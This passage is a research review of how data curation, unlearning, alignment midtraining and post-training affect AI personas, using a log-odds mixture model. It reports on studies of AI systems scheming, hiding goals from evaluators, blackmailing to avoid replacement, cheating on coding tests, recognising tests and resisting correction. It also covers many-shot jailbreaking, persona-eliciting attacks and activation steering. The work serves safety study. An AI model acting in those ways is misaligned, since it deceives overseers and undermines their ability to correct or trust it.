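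For example, after a prompt of ten heads and ten tails, the predictor correctly gives heads a probability of 50%. If the next three flips are heads, the target probability rises to 79%, because the coin is now almost certainly the heads-heavy one. The predictor's probability rises only to 56%, because after the prompt it assigns most of its probability to roughly fair coins. Leaving out the prompt doesn't fix this. The unprompted predictor reaches 92% after ten heads in a row, though the target never goes above 80%.

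In the experiments, tuned input vectors fell short of the best possible performance even with 25 of them instead of 6. LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the transformer's existing weights, was one of the weight changes that succeeded.

The proof depends on what the predictor has learned. If it has learned only two coins, with biases of one third and two thirds, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves both plausible. Genewein and colleagues also construct an artificial predictor that treats its prompt as a program for computing the desired mixture. This predictor can reach any mixture for which such a program exists. A language model that follows written instructions may have a little of this ability.

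The mixture limit offers little protection against someone who wants the model to play the same villain every time, since a long enough prompt can elicit any single persona the model has learned. The novelty limit helps when a persona needs skills the model lacks, but it probably doesn't help much against harmful dispositions, since most villains resemble characters in the training data.

Access to the network's inputs weakens even this. With tuned input vectors, an untrained transformer predicted flips of coins with random biases almost as well as the ideal predictor, though its performance dropped quickly on sequences longer than those used for tuning. Predicting coin flips is a very simple task, but the network had learned nothing about it beforehand.

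### Editing a persona out of the weights

Another way to remove a persona is to change the model's weights after normal training, which is called unlearning. Its advantage over curation is that the developer can show the model the exact behaviour to remove. Li and colleagues tried it on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. They chose five personas (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil) and paired each with a good counterpart, such as an honest and supportive persona for the sycophantic one. They wanted to remove the way of responding but keep the knowledge, so an edited model may still be able to describe a sycophant.

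The researchers wrote 200 questions for each persona and kept 50 for testing. They combined these 50 with five new system prompts to make 250 tests, each with an explicit instruction to adopt the unwanted persona. Another language model rated how strongly each answer expressed that persona.

Existing unlearning methods were unreliable. Most of them aim to stop a model from reproducing particular texts, but a model can still be rude with new wording. One method, NPO, made an 8-billion-parameter Llama much less able to reproduce its old rude answers, but its rudeness fell only from 94.7 to 91.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. With longer training and other settings, NPO almost eliminated sycophancy from the same model but did not reduce hallucination. Two other methods damaged the model's writing so badly that the judge could assess only 19 of the 250 answers in one case and 3 in the other, so the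 large drops in rudeness they seemed to produce can't be trusted.

Li and colleagues' own method, PACE, works on the network's internal activations. It starts from 400 pairs of answers to the same questions, one from the unwanted persona and one from its counterpart. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer gives a direction that stands for the persona. PACE then trains the weights to reduce this loss, averaged over the pairs:

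loss = max(0, s − c + m) + λ × (1 − cos θ)

Here s is how far the activations lie along the persona direction after a prompt that requests the persona, and c is the same quantity in the original model after a prompt that requests the counterpart. The margin m sets how far below c the training should push s. The angle θ is between the remaining parts of the activations in the two cases, so the second term keeps the model close to a state from which it can write a sensible answer. The number λ sets the weight of that term.

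The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Persona strength is 100 minus the forgetting score that Li and colleagues report. The general score is the average score on four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. It was 68.7 before editing.

| Persona | Strength before | Strength after | Strength after, best of five attacks | General score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
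| Sycophantic | 96.4 | 0 | 24.5 | 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 86.9 | 6.4 | 29.5 | 63.9 |
| Impolite | 96.3 | 0 | 0 | 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 58.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 64.3 |
| Evil | 35.9 | 0 | 8.5 | 66.1 |

In the attacks, another language model wrote five successive additions to each of the 50 test questions, after reading the edited model's earlier replies. The table gives the score of the answer that expressed the persona most strongly. Without the additions, the strength on these questions was 0.5 for sycophancy and 9.5 for hallucination. These two personas perhaps came back most because agreeing with people and giving confident answers are close to an assistant's normal behavior, so an edit may have less to remove that is distinctive. Editing out the impolite persona also worked when Li and colleagues translated the prompts into four other languages.

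The edit lowered this model's general ability score by between 2.6 and 4.9 points, and some other models lost more. Removing apathy from the 31-billion-parameter Gemma lowered its score from 79.2 to 66.4. Losses on individual tests can also be larger than the average loss. The impolite edit, for example, lowered the 12-billion-parameter Gemma's score on a test of general knowledge by about 14 points. The method worked unevenly on the larger models, where Li and colleagues trained only small added matrices. Sycophancy in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma still had a strength of 47.2 after the edit, and when a user repeated a friend's claim that variable-rate mortgages always end up cheaper, the edited model still praised the user's judgement.

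These scores do not come close to showing that a persona is inaccessible, because the definition covers every prompt and the whole distribution of answers. Each test used one answer, generated by choosing the most probable token at every step, so a strength of zero is weak evidence about what 10,000 random samples would contain. Five attempts with short additions are also few compared with what an attacker could try.

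Li and colleagues did not test whether an edited model relearns the persona after further fine-tuning, leaving that to future work. This is a serious gap because they justify the method by noting that users can remove any filter placed around a model with published weights, and those users can also fine-tune the model. An edited model that can still describe a sycophant, and was trained on text from millions of them, might need very few examples to become sycophantic again.

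## What decides how the assistant behaves by default?

Most people use an assistant for things like help with a spreadsheet or an explanation of a rash, not to change its character. Their requests provide almost no evidence about which persona will reply. In the mixture model, a context without evidence leaves the log-odds unchanged, so the villain replies in a fraction p of these conversations. The effort needed to elicit the villain has no bearing on this, because nobody is trying to elicit it. Availability matters little, since a persona can be available and still almost never appear.

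If an assistant holds ten million conversations a day and the villain persona has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering in each, the villain answers in about 1,000 of them. Reducing that chance a hundredfold would leave about 10.

However, users are affected by a persona's probability, p, in the finished assistant, whereas curation acts on the base model. Post-training comes between the two and can change p by far more than the corpus did.

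### How rewards shift the odds

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, to stop the new one from producing strange text that happens to score well. The usual penalty is the KL divergence of the new model from the original, multiplied by a coefficient τ. A larger τ keeps the new model closer to the original.

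Suppose the villain earns an average reward of r_V and the other personas earn r_R. Suppose also that training can change how often each of them appears but not how they write, and that their texts hardly overlap. If q is the villain's probability after training, then training tries to maximise

q × r_V + (1 − q) × r_R − τ × [q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p))]

The first two terms are the average reward, and the square brackets contain the KL divergence. At the maximum the derivative with respect to q is zero:

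r_V − r_R − τ × [log(q / (1 − q)) − log(p / (1 − p))] = 0

Rearranging this gives

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + (r_V − r_R) / τ

The new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the reward difference divided by τ. Rewards therefore change the odds as the words of a prompt do, by adding to the log-odds. If training can also change how the villain writes, the formula still holds, but r_V becomes an average that gives extra weight to the villain's best-rewarded answers.

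Direct preference optimisation, a common preference-training method, is designed to reach the same optimum. Supervised fine-tuning works differently, but for an ideal learner each example also adds to the log-odds.

The table applies the formula to the earlier invented example, in which curation lowers the villain's prior mass from 1% to 0.01%. The penalty coefficient τ is 0.1.

| Villain's reward compared with the rest | Change in log-odds | Villain's share without curation | Villain's share with curation |
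|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 lower | −5 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Equal | 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 higher | +5 | 3 in 5 | 1 in 68 |

Curation divides the villain's odds by about 100 in every row, but this matters much more in some rows than in others. When post-training penalises the villain, it becomes very rare with or without curation. When the rewards are equal, the corpus alone determines the outcome. The last row covers mistakes in the reward, such as raters who prefer flattery. A flatterer would then become the dominant persona in the uncurated model but remain fairly uncommon in the curated one.

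People who study scheming worry about the case in the middle row. If a schemer answers every training question exactly as an honest assistant would, it earns the same reward, so post-training cannot make it rarer.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, but real training usually stops earlier. Some developers also use a very small penalty or none at all. As τ approaches zero, even a tiny difference in reward determines which answer the model ends up favoring, and the prior matters mainly because training can only reinforce answers that the model produces.

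### Four corpora and one post-training recipe

Tice and colleagues came close to a direct test by giving the same post-training to models that differed only in their corpora. The four main corpora were the ordinary corpus, the filtered corpus, and two versions of the ordinary corpus with synthetic documents added throughout pretraining and midtraining, one with documents about misaligned AI and the other with documents about aligned AI.

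The models were tested on 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor. It can give the successor the goals the developers specified, or make it loyal to the model's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety.

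For each of the 2,671 questions that came from articles, other models wrote an average of about 2,800 synthetic documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the good choice, and about as many in which it makes the bad one. They wrote none for the 1,503 textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect extends to new situations.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. After post-training, the models also received instructions to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant (the HHH prompt). The last four rows show models trained on synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only during a final billion tokens of training after it.

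| Corpus | Articles, base model | Textbook, base model | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misalignment text throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Alignment text throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Misalignment text in midtraining | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Alignment text in midtraining | 6 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
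| Misalignment text at the very end | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Alignment text at the very end | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

After post-training, the unfiltered model and the one with alignment text throughout still differed greatly, at 34% and 9%. The formula predicts this if post-training hardly distinguished between the personas. That is likely, because its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the questions concern deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Filtering had a smaller effect, most of which disappeared after post-training.

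A more precise prediction of the formula fails. The same post-training should add the same amount to every model's log-odds, leaving the ratio between any two models' odds unchanged. Prompts that only tell the model it is an AI, used both before and after post-training, test this better than the HHH prompt. With these prompts, the eight models' rates of misaligned choices on the article questions ranged from 1% to 74% before post-training and from 12% to 48% after it. The unfiltered model's odds of a misaligned choice went from 8 times to 5 times those of the model with alignment text throughout, and from about 90 times to about 4 times those of the model that got alignment text only at the very end.

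Post-training seems to have made the models more alike, with the largest changes in those that the late documents had shifted most. These ratios are rough because they come from averages over thousands of questions, but that can't explain a change from 90 to 4. The change suggests that measurements on a base model can greatly exaggerate curation's effect on the finished assistant.

Better post-training or a stronger base model can apparently achieve as much as alignment documents do. Tice and colleagues also tested some published models of similar size. With the HHH prompt, one of them, OLMo-2 7B, chose the misaligned action on 8% of the article questions, even though its developers presumably didn't add documents about well-behaved AI. Adding such documents modestly lowered average scores on seven standard ability tests, by between two and four percentage points.

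### The model that read about misaligned AI throughout

The model that saw misalignment text throughout training was the worst of the four main models before post-training, but afterwards it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, 21% of the time compared with 34%.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to undesirable behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues make this argument about toxic text. In the mixture model, the added documents might raise p but also make the villain more distinct, so each post-training example of good behaviour would be stronger evidence against the villain.

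This could be true, but the results from the other models don't support it much. Adding the same kind of documents late made the finished assistants worse than the unfiltered model, at 42% and 43%. The model in the odd row also became less misaligned early in midtraining, before any post-training, even though the share of misalignment text in its training data had not changed. Tice and colleagues could not explain this. They could do only one training run per corpus, so the result may be due to chance. A developer would be rash to add stories of treacherous AI because of this result.

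### What a choice between two options measures

A model that guesses will choose the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered base model's 45% might mean either that it writes from a misaligned persona in nearly half of these situations or that it barely understands the questions. If it barely understands them, the fall to 9% may partly reflect a model learning which option an AI is supposed to pick. That model's success on textbook questions shows that it didn't just memorise answers, though those questions have the same format and similar themes.

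Tice and colleagues also tried documents that were less like the test. They rewrote old novels to include a kind AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn, and added these during midtraining. In a separate mix, they used stories about a virtuous character with an unusual name. Both did much worse than the documents about AIs in test-like dilemmas. The team points out that most of the text in a novel is plot and scenery, and that a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to generalize from such a story to a dilemma about designing a successor AI. Still, the results are some evidence against Marks and colleagues' recommendation to shape the assistant's character with stories about admirable AIs.

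On a personality questionnaire, models trained on different corpora scored nearly the same on the Big Five traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, though alignment text lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The documents seem to have changed what the model expects an AI to do in one kind of dilemma more than they changed its general character. Since p depends on the context, a developer can greatly reduce it for questions about shutdown without changing it for requests to fix code.

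### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 attempt to repeat the experiment under conditions closer to commercial practice. The researchers started with a model that had finished standard pretraining and was about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. A third version skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

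The formula seems to predict a lasting effect here, because a villainous persona can solve equations as well as any other and should earn the same reward. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three chose the aligned action much more often.

The three versions did not rank in the same order on other tests. One set used conversations, including real ChatGPT exchanges that tend to elicit deception and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The two versions with extra documents got similar scores on all but two of these tests. The version with aligned documents did better on blackmail, and the version with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Another set gave the models agent tasks, such as coding problems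 that they could pass only by cheating. The average scores of the three versions on this set did not differ significantly.

Reinforcement learning might have erased an earlier effect. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during this training, even though the rewards covered only things like mathematics and code. The training was therefore less neutral between personas than it looked. But it left a gap on the questions closest to the documents, so the documents may never have changed p much in other contexts. Both explanations may be partly true. OpenAI adds that 340 million tokens of one kind of fictional scenario may be too little.

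On the chat tests, both versions with extra documents did at least as well as the version without them. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment made the topic more salient, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. The researchers say it may also have made the models better at recognising tests, which would raise scores without improving behaviour outside tests.

### A shipping clerk with two possible motives

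Neither study could control how far post-training favoured one persona over another. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built an artificial setting where they could control this. An AI clerk in an invented country assigns ships' crews to trading runs. The clerk can either follow a charter, which gives each run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

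The researchers trained base models on memos, incident reports and similar documents about clerks with one of these motives. They then gave the models general training in following instructions and fine-tuned them on 8,192 sample assignments. In the ambiguous version, the charter and the profit motive lead to the same crew in every sample, so the samples don't favour either motive. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two motives lead to different crews.

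The results fit the formula well. After training on charter documents, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters), followed the charter in 90% of test cases. After training on profit documents, it chose the cheapest crew in 92%. A control model trained only on unrelated text followed the charter in 37% and chose the cheapest crew in 55%. More documents generally had a larger effect. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, charter choices rose from 18% with a million tokens of charter documents to 65% with 50 million. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed no effect at any amount.

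Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 samples (2%) with cases in which the clerk acted on the opposite motive. The charter model now made the charter's choice in 13% of cases, down from 90%, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew in 46%, down from 92%. The researchers describe this as a reversal in both directions, but in their full results the profit model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's choice, which it picked in 38% of cases.

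### Why 164 examples were enough

Only the 164 conflicting samples, 2% of the total, gave evidence about the clerk's motive, and they all favored the same one. The other 98% fit both motives equally well, so they add nothing to the log-odds. For an ideal learner that expects each kind of clerk to act on its own motive 95% of the time, each conflicting sample multiplies the odds by 19, and all 164 add about 480 nats to the log-odds. No plausible amount of midtraining could produce a prior strong enough to outweigh that. By this standard, it is surprising that any effect of midtraining remained.

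The formula predicts that the charter model will keep its *relative* advantage over the control model. The table compares the two models before and after the replacement. An odds ratio of 7 means the charter model's odds of following the charter instead of choosing the cheapest crew were 7 times the control model's.

| Model | Charter choices with ambiguous samples (charter model / control) | Odds ratio | Charter choices with 2% profit samples (charter model / control) | Odds ratio |
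|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% / 22% | 7 | 9% / 8% | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75% / 43% | 4 | 5% / 10% | 0.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 90% / 37% | 19 | 13% / 5% | 2.9 |

The advantage shrank in all three models and disappeared in two. As with Tice and colleagues' models, training on the same data made different models more similar. One likely reason is that ordinary fine-tuning changes a model more when the model gives an example a low probability. A charter model gives the profit samples a lower probability than the control does, so training on them changes it more. Only GLM-4.5-Air trained on profit documents fits the formula. Its odds of choosing the cheapest crew were 12 times the control's with ambiguous samples and 10 times with 2% charter samples. Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model for each condition, so small differences between cells may be due to chance.

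The paper gives three different sizes for the same 164 samples: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The samples were between 300 and 1,200 tokens long, so together they must have contained between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens, which rules out only the first figure. Training went through the samples twice and counted only the clerk's answers, about 2% of each sample, so only a few thousand tokens directly shaped the model. The number of examples is a better measure of effort here. The 190 million tokens of midtraining were about 47.5 million tokens of documents used four times.

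With a billion tokens of charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 17% of cases after the profit samples, compared with 13% before. A developer who finds a few hundred bad examples in the post-training data would do much better to remove them than to write more documents.

A developer who estimates p by interviewing the assistant can be badly wrong about what it will do. The charter models with and without the 2% of profit samples were equally accurate about the rules, recited them equally often and were about equally likely to say that they put rules before profit. But when they had to assign crews, the model without profit samples followed the charter in 90% of cases, and the model with them did so in 13%. The model with profit samples was also more sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more often as the charter's choice became more expensive.

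### Rules that fine-tuning didn't demonstrate

If post-training selects a persona that the model has already learned, it should also bring out parts of that persona that no post-training example showed. Baines and colleagues tested this with a charter of seven rules for choosing a crew. The fine-tuning samples now all followed the charter, but the choices in them depended on only five of the rules. The other two, a weekly limit on runs and a preference for crews with more deferrals, appeared only in the midtraining documents.

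After training on charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air followed the two rules missing from the fine-tuning demonstrations in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for the control. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents therefore helped, but both these models and the controls followed the demonstrated rules almost perfectly. Fine-tuning seems to have taught specific rules at least as much as it selected a law-abiding persona.

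Part of the benefit came from worked examples in the documents, which show a clerk applying a rule to particular crews. The benefit shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the examples of the two missing rules with general descriptions. When they removed worked examples of every rule for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, its charter choices after ambiguous fine-tuning fell from 65% to 37%, compared with 22% for the control. The role of examples matters because developers hope that documents can prepare an assistant for situations that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

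In a second setting, the researchers used midtraining documents to teach models an invented dialect of Python, then fine-tuned them on code that followed half of the dialect's rules. The models followed the other half less often after fine-tuning than before.

### Training that looks neutral

Baines and colleagues also replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments, and midtraining then mattered less. This differs from the prediction that midtraining should matter as much as before, since both motives lead to the rewarded answer and the reward difference should be zero. When a Gemma 4 model answered without writing out its reasoning, charter documents raised charter choices by only 8 percentage points, and both the charter model and the control came to prefer the cheapest crew. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word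 for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

The reward difference may not have been exactly zero. A clerk can make mistakes in acting on a motive, and if profit calculations went wrong slightly less often than charter rulings, the profit motive would have received slightly more reward. With τ at 0.01 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, an advantage of five percentage points in accuracy adds 5 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 150. This explanation is a guess, but it shows how hard it is to make training neutral.

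Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a similar problem with supervised training. They wrote about 2,500 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favours the documents because they provided about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

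An ideal learner could lose a value in this way if the unrelated answers were even slightly less typical of a compassionate assistant than of an indifferent one. Suppose 5,000 answers of 70 tokens each favour the indifferent assistant by 0.0001 nats per token. A reader would not notice such a small difference, but over 350,000 tokens it adds up to 35 nats. Real models probably also forget because new training changes the same weights that stored the old lesson.

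Tice and colleagues' models kept a large difference after much longer post-training and after later harmless fine-tuning. These models were trained on at least 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, compared with about 5 million for Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model. The larger amount may explain why more of the effect survived, but no experiment has varied the amount of both kinds of training systematically enough to confirm this.

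### Documents about the assistant's own values

Some later studies report better results from documents that explain how the assistant itself should behave, and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Chloe Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents based on a model specification, a developer's statement of how its model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on answers that follow the specification. Baines and colleagues retested the published models on scenarios in which an AI agent can do harm, and largely confirmed the reported rates.

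| Model | No alignment training | Fine-tuning only | Midtraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 14% | 11% |

Midtraining made a large difference to Qwen2.5, for which fine-tuning alone had not worked well, and a small one to Qwen3. This roughly fits the idea that the prior matters most where post-training falls short, though two models are too few to establish a pattern. Baines and colleagues also replaced some of Qwen3's fine-tuning answers with answers that violate the specification. In their version of the experiment, midtraining protected against this much less than the original paper suggests. They had to reconstruct the training code and the bad answers, which may explain some of the difference.

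Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) contrasts most clearly with OpenAI's result. According to Baines and colleagues, it found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, improved behaviour on agentic tests that differed from the training data. Some of the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. Training examples that explained why a response was right also worked better than examples that only gave the right response.

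Members of Tice's group have published two follow-ups. Cho, Tice and colleagues found that midtraining on a constitution helped in several settings, but less so when a model had to resist pressure or when later fine-tuning conflicted with it. O'Brien, Tice and colleagues found that midtraining can influence which traits a model picks up from later training, though the result depends on details of the setup.

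Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree because they used different documents. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about invented AIs, which a model may not learn to apply to the assistant it is about to become, while documents about Claude's constitution name the character they describe. Later training may also explain the disagreement, because OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, whereas a developer who writes a constitution will normally also train the model to follow it. When a developer does both, midtraining and post-training raise the same persona's log-odds, so comparing only the finished models can't show how much effect the documents would have if post-training rewarded something else.

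## How much harder does curation make a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an assistant to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Someone who wants one cares how much work it takes to make the assistant misbehave once, not how rarely it misbehaves with other people. In the simple mixture model, curation adds little to that work, since making a persona a hundred times rarer only about doubles the length of the prompt. But that result depends on every token of villainous text providing the same amount of evidence. In experiments, each additional example provides less evidence than the one before, so a rare persona may be harder to reach than the simple model predicts.

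### When each example counts for less

In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that a prompt containing a large number of examples of an assistant misbehaving can make a model misbehave in the same way, which they called many-shot jailbreaking. The unwanted answer became more likely as examples were added, with its negative log-likelihood falling as a power of their number. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced this result with Llama-3.1-8B.

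*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) expresses this pattern as an equation for log-odds. The researchers used sets of 1,000 questions that ask the model whether it would make a given statement. Three of the sets describe psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two describe kinds of nihilism. The researchers gave the model up to 128 questions with answers that fit the persona, then measured how likely it was to answer a new question as the persona would. The persona's answer is "no" half the time, so a model that had only learned to say "yes" would not score well.

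They also steered the model, which means adding a fixed direction that stands for the persona to its internal activations while it runs. They calculated this direction much as the unlearning method PACE does. Their equation is

log-odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α)

where N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the steering. The number b is the starting log-odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α describe how quickly examples add evidence. Bigelow and colleagues fitted these four numbers separately for each persona and each model.

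The last term replaces the evidence nd in the simple model. It follows from assuming that the nth example adds evidence in proportion to n^(−α). If α is 0, every example counts equally. If α is 0.5, the hundredth example adds a tenth as much evidence as the first, and the total grows with the square root of the number of examples. The researchers took this form from earlier measurements instead of deriving it from a theory of personas. Later examples may add less evidence because the personas that remain plausible are increasingly similar. Another possible reason is that the questions in a set resemble one another, so later ones may mostly repeat the evidence from earlier ones.

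Without steering, the persona reaches even odds when

N = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

Lowering a persona's prior mass from 1% to 0.01% doubles the gap −b from 4.6 to 9.2 nats, which multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by 2^(1 / (1 − α)). The table assumes the attacker needed 20 examples before curation. The values of α are illustrative, not fitted.

| Evidence grows with | α | Examples before curation | Examples after curation | Change |
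|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 20 | 40 | 2 times as many |
| N^0.75 | 0.25 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 times as many |
| Square root of N | 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 4 times as many |
| N^0.25 | 0.75 | 20 | 320 | 16 times as many |

If evidence grows with the square root of N, where N is the number of examples, then the number of examples needed grows with the square of the gap, so doubling the gap quadruples it. Square-root growth also violates a condition of the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, which requires each new sentence to provide at least a fixed amount of evidence. A long enough prompt still works under this equation, because the square root of N has no upper limit.

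Curation is therefore a better defence against prompts with many examples than the simple model predicts, though this may not help much in practice. A question with a yes-or-no answer is a few dozen tokens long, so 80 of them take only a few thousand tokens, and many commercial models accept prompts of hundreds of thousands. Larger models may also need fewer examples, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama began to match the personas after only a few.

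A short test can mislead a developer. In the square-root row, the equation predicts that the curated model would answer as the persona about 1% of the time after 20 examples, 10% after 47 and 90% after 123. A developer who tests it with only 20 examples would see almost nothing wrong.

### Steering as a stand-in for curation

The equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation was about the same for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama. The equation also predicted the number of examples at which a persona takes over, with a correlation of 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 in Qwen.

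These correlations are a little less impressive than they sound. Most of the omitted steering strengths lay between others that the researchers had used, and the curves rise smoothly from near 0 to near 1, so a reasonable guess would also do well. The equation also describes averages over 100 random sets of examples, and a single prompt may behave differently. Still, the equation fits 725 combinations of steering and prompt length with only four numbers, which is good evidence that the two effects add in log-odds.

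Steering against a persona lowers its log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, as a lower prior would, so the model needs more examples before it adopts the persona. Curation should have a similar effect. However, Bigelow and colleagues tested steering without changing the corpus, and editing the corpus might change γ and α as well as b. The narcissism questions show that γ matters. Llama needed more examples to adopt the narcissistic persona than the others, and steering towards it had less effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these questions are weaker evidence of the persona.

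If steering and the prior are interchangeable, anyone who can steer a model can cancel a change in its prior. Curation that makes a persona a hundred times rarer lowers its log-odds by 4.6, and steering with a × m equal to 4.6 would raise them back. This works only up to a point, because very strong steering made the models answer at random. Steering also had no clear effect on one small model, Phi-4-mini, and it requires access to the network's activations, which users of a commercial assistant don't have.

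### A persona that comments on the corpus

A model's "yes" to a question about psychopathy doesn't show that it would help someone commit a crime. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested how models trained on different corpora respond to requests for real harm.

The researchers annotated 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus, by inserting a short reflection into each, averaging 53 tokens. They first wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. A language model with the constitution in its prompt then read the beginning of each document and wrote a reflection on it in the first person, as the assistant they hoped to create might. Half of the annotated text came from documents that a classifier had rated as harmful, and the other half was a random sample of the rest.

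A special marker came before each reflection and, in post-training, before the assistant's answers. The models learned to write reflections but not to predict the marker, and they could not use a reflection to predict the rest of its document. Annotation can give an attacker a tag that elicits a villainous persona, but this marker should elicit a persona that the developer wants, and the developer can put it before every answer.

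The researchers compared five versions of pretraining:

- the ordinary corpus
- the ordinary corpus with no training on documents rated as harmful
- reflections throughout pretraining
- reflections only in midtraining
- reflections at both stages, so that the model saw each one twice

They trained all five versions at two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned every model, with supervision, on the same 300,000 short conversations, a tenth of which concerned safety. The answers in these conversations came from the same generator as the reflections and also cited the constitution.

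### Attack success

Minder and colleagues tested the models on eight collections of harmful requests and known attacks. For most of them, an attack counted as successful if another language model judged at least one of five answers harmful. At both sizes, all three models trained with reflections resisted the attacks better on average than the two trained without them. The model trained on reflections only during midtraining did at least as well as the one trained on them throughout. The larger model with reflections at both stages failed on 12% of requests on average.

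The filtered model, by contrast, was no safer under attack than the ordinary one. This is weak evidence against filtering in general because the classifier was very imprecise. When a stronger model rechecked 975 documents that the classifier had given its highest harm rating, it confirmed the rating for 2.7% and judged 61% harmless. The researchers did not check how much harmful text the classifier had missed, so the filter may have left much of it in the data while removing a lot of harmless text.

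All five versions refused harmless requests at similar rates, so the reflections did not simply teach the models to refuse more. Minder and colleagues also tested SafeLM, an outside model whose developers had filtered and rewritten harmful web text. Attacks on SafeLM succeeded less often than on the small models with reflections, but it refused 33% of harmless requests. When they fine-tuned SafeLM's base model with their own method, it refused only 17% of harmless requests, but attacks succeeded more often.

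The pretraining corpus affected the success rate of attacks less than the answers used in post-training did. At the smaller model size, the average success rate ranged from 13.9% to 19.4% across the five corpora. The odds of success differed by a factor of at most 1.5, far less than the hundredfold reduction in the invented example. The researchers then repeated post-training with the same questions but with the original answers from the source datasets. The success rate rose to between 35.1% and 43.7%, an increase of at least 15 percentage points for every corpus. For the larger model with reflections at both stages, it rose from 12% to 39%.

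Some of the gain in resistance may come from training on any tidy synthetic text, rather than from the content of the reflections. In further experiments at the smaller size, the team replaced the reflections with plain summaries of the documents. Resistance still improved slightly compared with the ordinary corpus, though the models followed the constitution hardly any better.

### Values needed an early start

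Two tests measured how the same models behave without an attack. The first has 678 situations, each with four possible actions, only one of which follows the constitution. The second has dilemmas that nothing in training targeted, each with two options, at least one of them risky. In one dilemma, an AI finds fabricated results in a drug trial and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug.

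At the larger size, the model with reflections throughout pretraining followed the constitution in 66.7% of situations, versus 55.2% for the ordinary model. In the dilemmas, it chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the model that saw reflections only in midtraining. Reflections in midtraining alone therefore did not reduce risky choices in the dilemmas, though they were enough for jailbreak resistance.

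The early reflections did not help on dilemmas about accepting correction from humans, where the ordinary model chose the risky option least often. This exception is worrying for anyone who wants an AI that people can retrain or switch off.

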